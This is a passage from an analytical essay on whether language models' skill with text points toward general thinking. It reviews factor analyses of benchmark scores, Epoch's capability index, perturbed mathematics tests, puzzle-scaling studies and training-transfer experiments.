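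LeCun and Browning's claim has also become hard to test, because the leading systems learn from images and from solving problems as well as from language. If one of them came to think as well as people do, LeCun and Browning could fairly say that it had learned from more than language. But for the same reason, their claim gives little basis for predicting that such a system will fail.

### What good prediction requires

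Ilya Sutskever has given the main argument that learning to predict text can lead to understanding. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes, he said that a network trained to predict the next word is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. The reasoning is roughly that the words people write depend on what is going on in the world. A network can predict many words from grammar and common phrases, but to do better it has to keep track of what the text is about. For example, the closing balance on a bank statement depends on all the payments above it, so a network that cannot add will usually get it wrong. Since training keeps reducing the network's errors, it should eventually favour networks that can add.

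This explains why prediction can teach a network more than grammar, but it doesn't guarantee how much more. If only one word in a thousand depended on real reasoning, a network that predicted all the others perfectly would be right 99.9 per cent of the time without being able to reason at all. (These figures are invented, and no real network predicts text nearly this well.) High average accuracy can therefore hide a complete failure on the words that require reasoning. Training on problems with checkable answers partly corrects for this, because the network is rewarded only if its final answer is right.

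Mitchell replies that the mistakes models make show that any world models they have "are not like ours". A model can do advanced mathematics and then fail at a problem for schoolchildren, or summarise a book that does not exist as confidently as one that does. Sutskever agrees that something is missing, and said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He is more willing than Mitchell, though, to say that they understand the world.

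A world model can be unlike ours and still be useful. A sailor with a chart and a fisherman who steers by landmarks have different models of the same coast. Both usually get home, but the fisherman would get lost on an unfamiliar coast, and the sailor could be wrecked by a mistake on the chart. A language model's strange mistakes show that it differs from a person, but to judge how close it is to general thinking, we need to know when it makes them. Mitchell says that models struggle when a task differs enough from their training data. If she is right, the difference is serious, because general thinking largely means coping with unfamiliar problems.

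### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Early in 2026 a commentary in Nature went further than Sutskever and declared that machines already had artificial general intelligence. It argued mainly that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Since nobody is perfect at everything, it argued, general intelligence should require only "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. The commentary appealed to clear cases of general intelligence to decide how much is sufficient.

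Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, answers that the commentary mistakes a performance of intelligence for intelligence. He writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that we shouldn't infer that it does. He also finds the reasoning circular, because engineers design language models to produce the kind of text that people take as a sign of intelligence. Such text therefore cannot be independent proof that the models are intelligent.

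The charge of circularity is a good one when success depends on someone's impression, because a model trained on people's judgements may learn to sound thoughtful whether or not its answer is good. It is much weaker when the result can be checked. Salvaggio admits that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same is true of a machine that produces correct proofs.

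His distinction between knowing and behaving as if one knows also matters less for general thinking, which depends on what a system does. The commentary has a different weakness. The definition, as Salvaggio quotes it, requires strong performance in several areas but does not specifically require success with unfamiliar problems. A model could do well in many school and university subjects because it had seen a lot of material on each. That breadth would be impressive, but solving problems that have no ready method is harder.

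### Inside a language model

Salvaggio bases his case partly on his view that a language model shuffles words towards their most plausible neighbours. Researchers can now examine what happens inside a model more directly. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that most of the human brain's work is automatic and hidden from us, but that a small part of it, the global workspace, becomes available for many uses at once, so that we can describe it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

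The researchers looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each of a system's inputs would change each of its outputs. Here the inputs are the patterns of activity inside the network, and the outputs are the words it may go on to produce. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". For example, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might represent "spider" internally before it writes "eight". The lens is meant to detect such concepts even if the word never appears in the answer.

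Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. MindBlog reports that it had all five properties they were looking for in a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that it lies in a band of middle layers, between those that take in the text and those that produce the next word. If the finding holds up, "shuffling words" is a poor description of what a model does, because it can use some of its internal concepts flexibly before turning them into words.

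The finding has less to do with the human evidence about language and thought than it may seem. A global workspace separates what we can report from what happens automatically, whereas the brain scans separate language from reasoning. These divisions don't match, since a person can do simple sums automatically and choose words carefully. The lens also finds concepts by their effect on words, so it might miss something important that the model cannot easily put into words.

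Anthropic was studying its own technology, but it sought outside criticism. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists Dehaene and Naccache among the experts Anthropic invited, and their questions led to changes while the work was under way. They helped to develop the workspace theory, so they know it well but are not neutral about its importance. In the title of their commentary, they ask whether Claude is conscious, which is a different question from how well it thinks. Even a perfect match with the human workspace would not show whether the model reasons correctly with the concepts it holds there, or whether it can still do so on unfamiliar problems.

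## Whether scores on different tests rise together

A model's success at language is evidence of its other abilities only if models that are good at language tend to be good at other things too. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same tests and seeing whether the scores rise together. If they do, a gain on one test is a sign of gains elsewhere, which supports the idea that progress on language is a step toward general thinking. But success on several tests is then weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent.

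### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. If the models that do well on a mathematics test also do well on a coding test, the correlation is positive, and it is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. When the correlation is 0.7, differences on one test are associated with about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variation on the other.

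Ten tests give 45 pairwise correlations, which researchers often summarise with principal component analysis. This method finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to another. If this component accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores.

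If three tests are scaled to have a variance of 1 and each correlates at 0.7 with the other two, the first component accounts for 80 per cent of their total variance, which is 3. The first component gives the tests equal weight because the correlations are all equal. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so the component is the sum of the three scores divided by √3. The variance of the sum is 3 from the tests themselves plus 6 × 0.7 from the correlations, because each of the three pairs counts twice, which makes 7.2. Dividing the sum by √3 divides its variance by 3, leaving 2.4, or 80 per cent of 3.

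If k tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for [1 + (k − 1)r]/k of the variance. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, that share would be a third with three tests, but only a tenth with ten. A high share is therefore stronger evidence that scores rise together when it comes from many tests.

### One factor or several

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors were needed to explain test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73. Krakauer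 reports that Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for such disagreements in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The results of factor analysis depend on the models and tests analyzed, so researchers who use different ones may get different factors. The paper introduced a method called ADeLe, which avoids this by rating how much of each ability a question requires, regardless of which models answer it.

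Newer collections mostly yield one large factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) and found a median correlation of 0.73. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one test was nearly as good a guide to its rank on a test in a different category as to its rank on another test in the same category.

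Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The topics included science questions, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores. Each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was between 0.77 and 0.94. If one factor explains everything the tests share, the correlation between two tests should be the product of their loadings, or about 0.63 to 0.87 here.

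In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half the variance. The analysis covered more tests, including some that require a model to watch videos or operate a computer. Epoch estimated the many missing scores from similar cases. Having more tests also lowers the share slightly. At an average correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 60 per cent for five tests and 51 per cent for forty.

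Epoch also found a second, much smaller dimension, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively bad at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has concentrated on coding and computer work, so the second dimension may reflect one company's priorities.

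### Old models and new ones

Models released years apart differ on almost everything, which can make unrelated abilities look connected. In a group that ranges from toddlers to adults, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI acknowledges that its correlations have this problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the later model would score higher on nearly any test.

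Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of a core set of tests. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor, but most of the factor remains when each model is compared with the trend for its release date.

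He writes that all 28 of the original correlations among six benchmarks were positive, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. Elsewhere he lists eight benchmarks, which make 28 pairs. The correlations averaged 0.82 and the lowest was 0.42, but the results depend on the choice of tests. When he included MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, its correlation with the coding test HumanEval was only 0.04.

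Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of the tests:

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He describes this as a rise and fall. In 2023, companies were all building larger versions of much the same model, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise and trained some models to reason at length before answering.

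That explanation is plausible, but the groups are too small to confirm it. With seven models and a true correlation of 0.8, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere from 0.12 to 0.97. Krakauer checked for a second factor by comparing the scores with 10,000 random shuffles of them, and found none in any group large enough to test. He accepts that the last group, with only four models, is too small to be conclusive.

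He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes partly at the expense of another. After he subtracted the factor from the scores on the five core tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting the factor automatically produces negative correlations. The five tests had almost equal weights in it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on others. For five tests with equal leftover variance, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25, so an average of −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off. Some pairs, such as hard mathematics and hard science, stayed positive, which is more interesting because the arithmetic does not require it.

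### How Epoch turns many scores into one

Epoch relies on the general factor in its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. No one benchmark can track progress over many years. Tests that suited GPT-3 are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the tests no longer separate them, and a test that suits current models would have been far too hard for GPT-3.

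*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put different tests on a common scale. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, researchers can use those models' scores to work out how much harder the new one is. They can then compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new test. Examination boards use similar statistics to compare students who took different exams.

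Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML, while a model at 140 should score 25 per cent and 39 per cent. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to 145.4, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

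Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Its *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability has risen in roughly a straight line over time. The method does not build in this trend, because it uses no release dates or amounts of computing power.

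The index assumes a single capability, however. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at coding gets a number in between, so a rising index is not evidence that the model's abilities are rising together. Better evidence is Epoch AI's finding that one number per model predicts the separate scores fairly well. Highly specialised models can still get misleadingly low values, and any errors in the benchmarks carry over to the index, for instance when a developer has trained a model for a particular test.

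Epoch also calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as you would expect from a model that scores 160 overall, but worse at other things. Epoch scales these versions to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software.

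The index is most useful to the first-step inference as a measure of how fast models are improving. It has no maximum and no score that represents general thinking, so knowing that the best models gained ten points in a year doesn't tell us how many points remain. Epoch AI also notes that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI systems, not for people.

### Why the scores might rise together

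A general factor in the scores does not prove that each model has a general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested another explanation for people's scores, which works just as well for machines. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and that each test uses 700 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, or 70 per cent of those each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. Three such tests would produce the 80 per cent in the earlier example, although no single ability is responsible.

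Test scores can help predict how a model will do on new tasks whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Even without a general ability, a model that does well on old tasks will probably do well on new ones that use the same small skills. The prediction fails only when a new task needs skills that the tests left out.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects size. Bigger networks trained on more text tend to do better at everything, so researchers mistake size for a mental ability when they use a statistical method designed for people, who have no such common cause. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities determine the scores. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor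 disappeared. His model also predicted results on held-out tests better than a rival method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores by principal component analysis and ignores measurement error.

But if making a network bigger improves everything, the improvement is still general, whatever we call its cause. Kearns's result matters more when a score has risen for some other reason. If a company raises its coding score by building a bigger model, we should expect its other scores to rise too, but we can't assume that if it trained the model on many coding problems instead. Correlations across models mix these two cases.

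Epoch AI similarly distinguishes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything.

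Early language models overtook specialised programs on many tasks after training mainly to predict ordinary text, which suggests a deep connection between abilities. But Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics when Anthropic concentrated on coding, which Epoch considers weak evidence that the connection is contingent. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though training on one industry might still help with others.

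Even in a contingent world, models could keep improving at most things for as long as developers could afford it. Someone who only wants to know whether machines will do most office tasks might not care whether each improvement required separate spending. But general thinking includes handling unfamiliar problems, and developers can't collect training examples of a problem nobody has thought of.

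### What the tests measure

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. A mathematics benchmark has little construct validity if a model can pass it by recognising familiar questions. Kearns points out that people who want a machine to do their taxes care about whether it can do the mathematics, not about its benchmark score.

A test's name can misdescribe what it measures, even when nobody has cheated. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialist knowledge. High correlations between tests are another reason to doubt their names. If models rank in nearly the same order on tests called "science", "coding" and "reasoning", the scores are weak evidence of three separate abilities, though one ability might really underlie all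 three.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to speak of a model's achievement rather than its intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, the use of what someone has learned, from fluid ability, reasoning about new problems. Ilić and Gignac found good evidence of crystallised ability in language models but little evidence of fluid ability, and general thinking depends heavily on fluid ability.

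Haznitrama and colleagues thought that popular benchmarks overlapped too much to reveal basic mental abilities, so they adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. One was Raven's matrices, in which a person works out the missing piece of a pattern. In another, the task was to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening a box unnecessarily. The third was the test Baldo's stroke patients had taken, in which the rule for sorting cards changes. In the last two, the models could see their earlier moves and didn't have to remember them.

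Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks. So the general factor seems to extend to tests rather unlike those benchmarks, though the sample is small.

The format of the questions made a big difference. When the matrices were strings of letters and symbols, nine volunteers got about 44 per cent right, while GPT-5 got 54 per cent when it chose from a list of answers and 61 per cent when it wrote its own. When the matrices were pictures, people in an earlier study averaged 81 per cent, but the best of the ten models got about 49 per cent. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

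All ten benchmarks behind the 75 per cent figure mainly tested written questions and tasks, which supports the complaint that most tests are text-based. The factor may therefore partly reflect skill with text. GPT-5 also did better with text in the hardest version of the box test. It scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description containing no new information. It could evidently work out what to do next but had trouble reading the picture.

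Scores on the picture matrices did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign of a separate ability for abstract visual reasoning. But only six models had scores on both tests, and much of the correlation comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 while none of the others reached 10. Without that model, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.65.

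### People and models on one scale

A single scale is much harder to defend when it covers people as well as models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains that most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, and a single number can't show that each group is ahead on a different test.

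The researchers therefore described each test-taker by four abilities, which each benchmark drew on in different proportions. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and legacy question answering. The test-takers included the models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Four abilities predicted scores that the researchers had left out much better than a single scale did.

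By late August 2026 the best models were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 95 per cent and experts scored 81. The researchers doubt that this means the models are better at science, because the tests reward broad factual knowledge. Models had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence, but not experts. The apparent human lead in question answering is meaningless because nobody had given the latest models those old tests.

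These results depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available. Without added assumptions, different runs of the analysis gave different sets of abilities. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as average people at everything, and to assume that each new model in a series would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places. In those four, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

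Their formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable for an exam that adds up marks, but a brilliant planner can't drive safely without seeing the road. The researchers tried a version in which a task required all its abilities at once, but the calculation never reached a stable answer. The data are evidently too sparse to show which version is closer to the truth.

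### Jagged ability

Many researchers call the abilities of language models jagged, meaning that a model can be strong at one task and weak at another that people find similar. In her 2026 essay, Mitchell claims that although skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks in people, it does not in AI. Her claim seems to contradict the evidence for a general factor.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate how a model ranks from how well it scores. Suppose that three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 10, 20 and 30 on another. The models rank in the same order on both tests, and the correlation is 1. But if people find the two tests equally hard, the models are extremely jagged. A person who scored 80 on the first test would probably score about 80 on the second, while the best model scores 30. A correlation between models can't reveal this weakness, because all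 the models share it.

AI models could realistically share a weakness, because companies train similar networks on similar text. Many of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested had trouble with pictures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests another shared weakness in its July announcement of EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems can learn from experience. The systems did badly on the test, although people take it for granted that a player will improve with practice.

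A model can also do much better on some tests than on others even when scores are strongly correlated. Suppose that ten tests all correlate at 0.7 and that the scores follow a bell curve. A typical model's best and worst results, measured relative to other models, will then be about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If each test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the gap is about 25 points. The model's average would still be a good guide to its score on an eleventh test of the same kind, but it would sometimes be badly wrong.

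A model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on others, so Mitchell's claim is too strong if it means that one score doesn't help predict another. The claim is much more convincing as a warning against judging machines as we judge people. An employer can safely assume that a job applicant who writes a clear legal argument will notice if two dates in a contract contradict each other, but should check whether a language model that writes the same argument will notice too.

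## Experiments with altered questions, altered training and new tasks

An employer can use correlations to see which abilities usually go together, but correlations don't show what a particular model has learned, or whether it learned one thing by learning another. To find out, researchers run experiments in which they reword questions that a model can already answer, train copies of one model in different ways, or invent puzzles meant to be unlike anything in its training data.

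### Rewording school mathematics

GSM8K is a benchmark of school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95 per cent of the problems. But the problems were public, so the models might have been recalling answers instead of working them out.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates so that a computer could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new versions.

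Most of the models scored lower on the altered questions, but often only slightly. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, dropped from 85 to 81 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 95. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that contamination might explain the drops. But the test had only 100 questions, so a score of 85 has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Most of the drops were statistically significant by the test they chose, which treats the score on the original problems as exact. The researchers concede that the drops are not significant by another test, which allows for error in both scores.

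The effect was much larger when the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Sunday's number is 88, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. OpenAI's o1-mini, which worked through problems before answering, and a small model from Meta both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

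| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Some models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, though others improved considerably. The models had apparently learned that every number in a school problem should be used, which is usually true. This is a small-scale version of Dreyfus's problem of relevance, and good models still often failed at it in 2024.

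Some of the altered problems are odd, however. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3 "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60. OpenAI's o1-preview answered $39, which is the difference for the loaves and muffins left over. That answer is wrong, but subtracting the donated items is a reasonable guess at why anyone would mention them. People expect speakers to mention only what matters, and some schoolchildren would surely subtract the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a change of names would not confuse a child who understood the mathematics, but they report no scores from children.

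The researchers suspect that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the models' methods were unreliable and that scores on the original problems didn't reveal this. o1-preview ignored the distraction three times out of four, so it must have some way of identifying which information is relevant.

The researchers also made problems harder by adding conditions that affect the answer. A 60-minute phone call costs $31 at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. If the rate drops to 30 cents after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get 25 per cent off, the same call costs $18. With two extra conditions of this kind, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 79 to 42 per cent and that of GPT-4o from 95 to 88, while o1-preview's hardly changed, going from 93 to 94.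 All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them had already overcome one weakness and reduced the other, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### Puzzles that get longer

Several of the same researchers then tested models that reason at length before answering, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because of results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, as they would if the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data.

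The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at eight, which take 255.

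In every puzzle, each reasoning model eventually reached a length at which it almost never succeeded. As the models approached that length, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues thought the models might have met "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

A reply appeared the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that some of the puzzles tested how much a model could write, and that others had no solution. One puzzle was to get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there too. The boat held three people when there were more than three pairs, and a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs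 across.

The complaint about writing is also partly right. The models could produce at most about 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text they read and write. If each move takes ten tokens, that is enough for 6,400 moves, but a puzzle with 13 discs needs 8,191. No model could have written out the full solution, however well it understood the puzzle.

But these objections explain only the failures on the longest puzzles. Eight discs need just 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Claude was already failing at that size. It also failed to get three pairs across the river, which is possible in 11 moves.

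Small slips might explain some of those failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will solve the tower with five discs 97 per cent of the time, with eight discs 77 per cent, with ten 36 per cent and with twelve only 2 per cent. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, although on a graph its reasoning seems to collapse suddenly. Slips would also explain why giving the models the method did not help, since they may have known it already. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves, which would show that a model knows the method.

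Slips are a poor explanation for Claude's failures on the river puzzle, where it typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that longer versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so models have seen few solutions. If so, the models depended on familiar examples more than a good reasoner should. Even failures that are only slips count against a machine that has to carry out a long task without supervision.

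### Whether people fail in the same way

Few people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake either. We need to know how people do on the same task before treating a machine's failure as a sign that it can't reason.

Haznitrama and colleagues made such a comparison, using psychological tests instead of altered word problems. In a test that involves finding tokens hidden in boxes, 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was mostly in remembering. The models always had the record, but several of them could not use it and scored close to zero on the hardest picture version.

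In the card-sorting test, weaker models shown pictures made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. Some drifted away from it, and others went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a test can be hard for people and for machines for different reasons. Altering a question may therefore make it harder for one but not the other, and an experimenter would have to test both.

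### Training copies of one model in different ways

Altered questions show what a finished model can do, but not which parts of its training produced those abilities. To measure transfer, or improvement on one kind of task from training on another, researchers have to control the training.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized model that had learned to predict text, and trained copies of it further on only mathematics problems. Some copies learned by imitation, reproducing correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and training strengthened whatever had led to a correct answer.

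The researchers then tested the copies on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table shows the average scores, with the better at mathematics of two imitating copies. (The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

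| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved, on average, at everything else, while the copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had trained. But those models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

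Much of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single test of planning, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both copies scored over 65. Without that test, imitation raised the average from 36.6 to 37.5, and reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2. Imitation lowered the score for writing programs from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6. Part of the jump in planning may have come from learning to give answers in the required form, since the original model had not been trained to answer questions.

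The researchers think that imitation damages what a model has already learned by changing the model too much. They measured how far the typical pattern of activity inside the network moved during training. On mathematics problems it moved 19.2 units with imitation and 8.5 with reinforcement learning, which fits their explanation. But on tasks that need little reasoning it moved almost equally far, 38.2 and 36.9 units, although one copy had become much worse at these tasks and the other better. Something other than the distance moved must account for that difference in performance.

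The experiment shows that training on mathematics can improve a model's programming, which matters for the first-step inference. But the training may have taught the model very little about programming, and may just have made it use more carefully what it had already learned from reading a great deal of code. Shojaee and colleagues found similar evidence in mathematics. They let models with and without reasoning training write the same total amount of text, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On one well-known test, the two kinds of model did about equally well, so there the training had mainly made good answers more frequent. On harder and newer problems, the models with reasoning training were clearly better.

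*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tested whether learning from text could help with tasks that don't involve text. Researchers froze most of GPT-2, including the parts that relate one word to another, and retrained only the input and output layers and a small number of parameters in between. The network could then do numerical calculations, classify images and predict how proteins fold about as well as networks trained from scratch for each task.

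So the machinery that a network develops for language can be useful for other tasks. But the researchers had to fit new layers for each task, and the result was only about as good as training a network from scratch. GPT-2 had developed general ways of combining information, which somebody could connect to a new problem, but it had not learned about proteins by reading.

A more recent experiment bears on the claim that models cannot follow a method they have been given. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to carry out random programs that did nothing useful, one step at a time. The network could then run programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logic puzzles. It used a technique that keeps long calculations within a limited amount of text. The result suggests that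 nothing inherent in networks of this type prevents them from following a procedure exactly. It doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text will learn to do so, because this network was trained only to run programs.

Experiments like these are the most direct way to find out whether one ability leads to another. But researchers outside the big companies can rarely afford to train copies of the largest models, where transfer may be different.

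### Puzzles that are meant to be unfamiliar

General thinking includes solving problems that have no ready method, and the best-known attempt to test this is a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving all the objects to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare by memorising rules, and the rules need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

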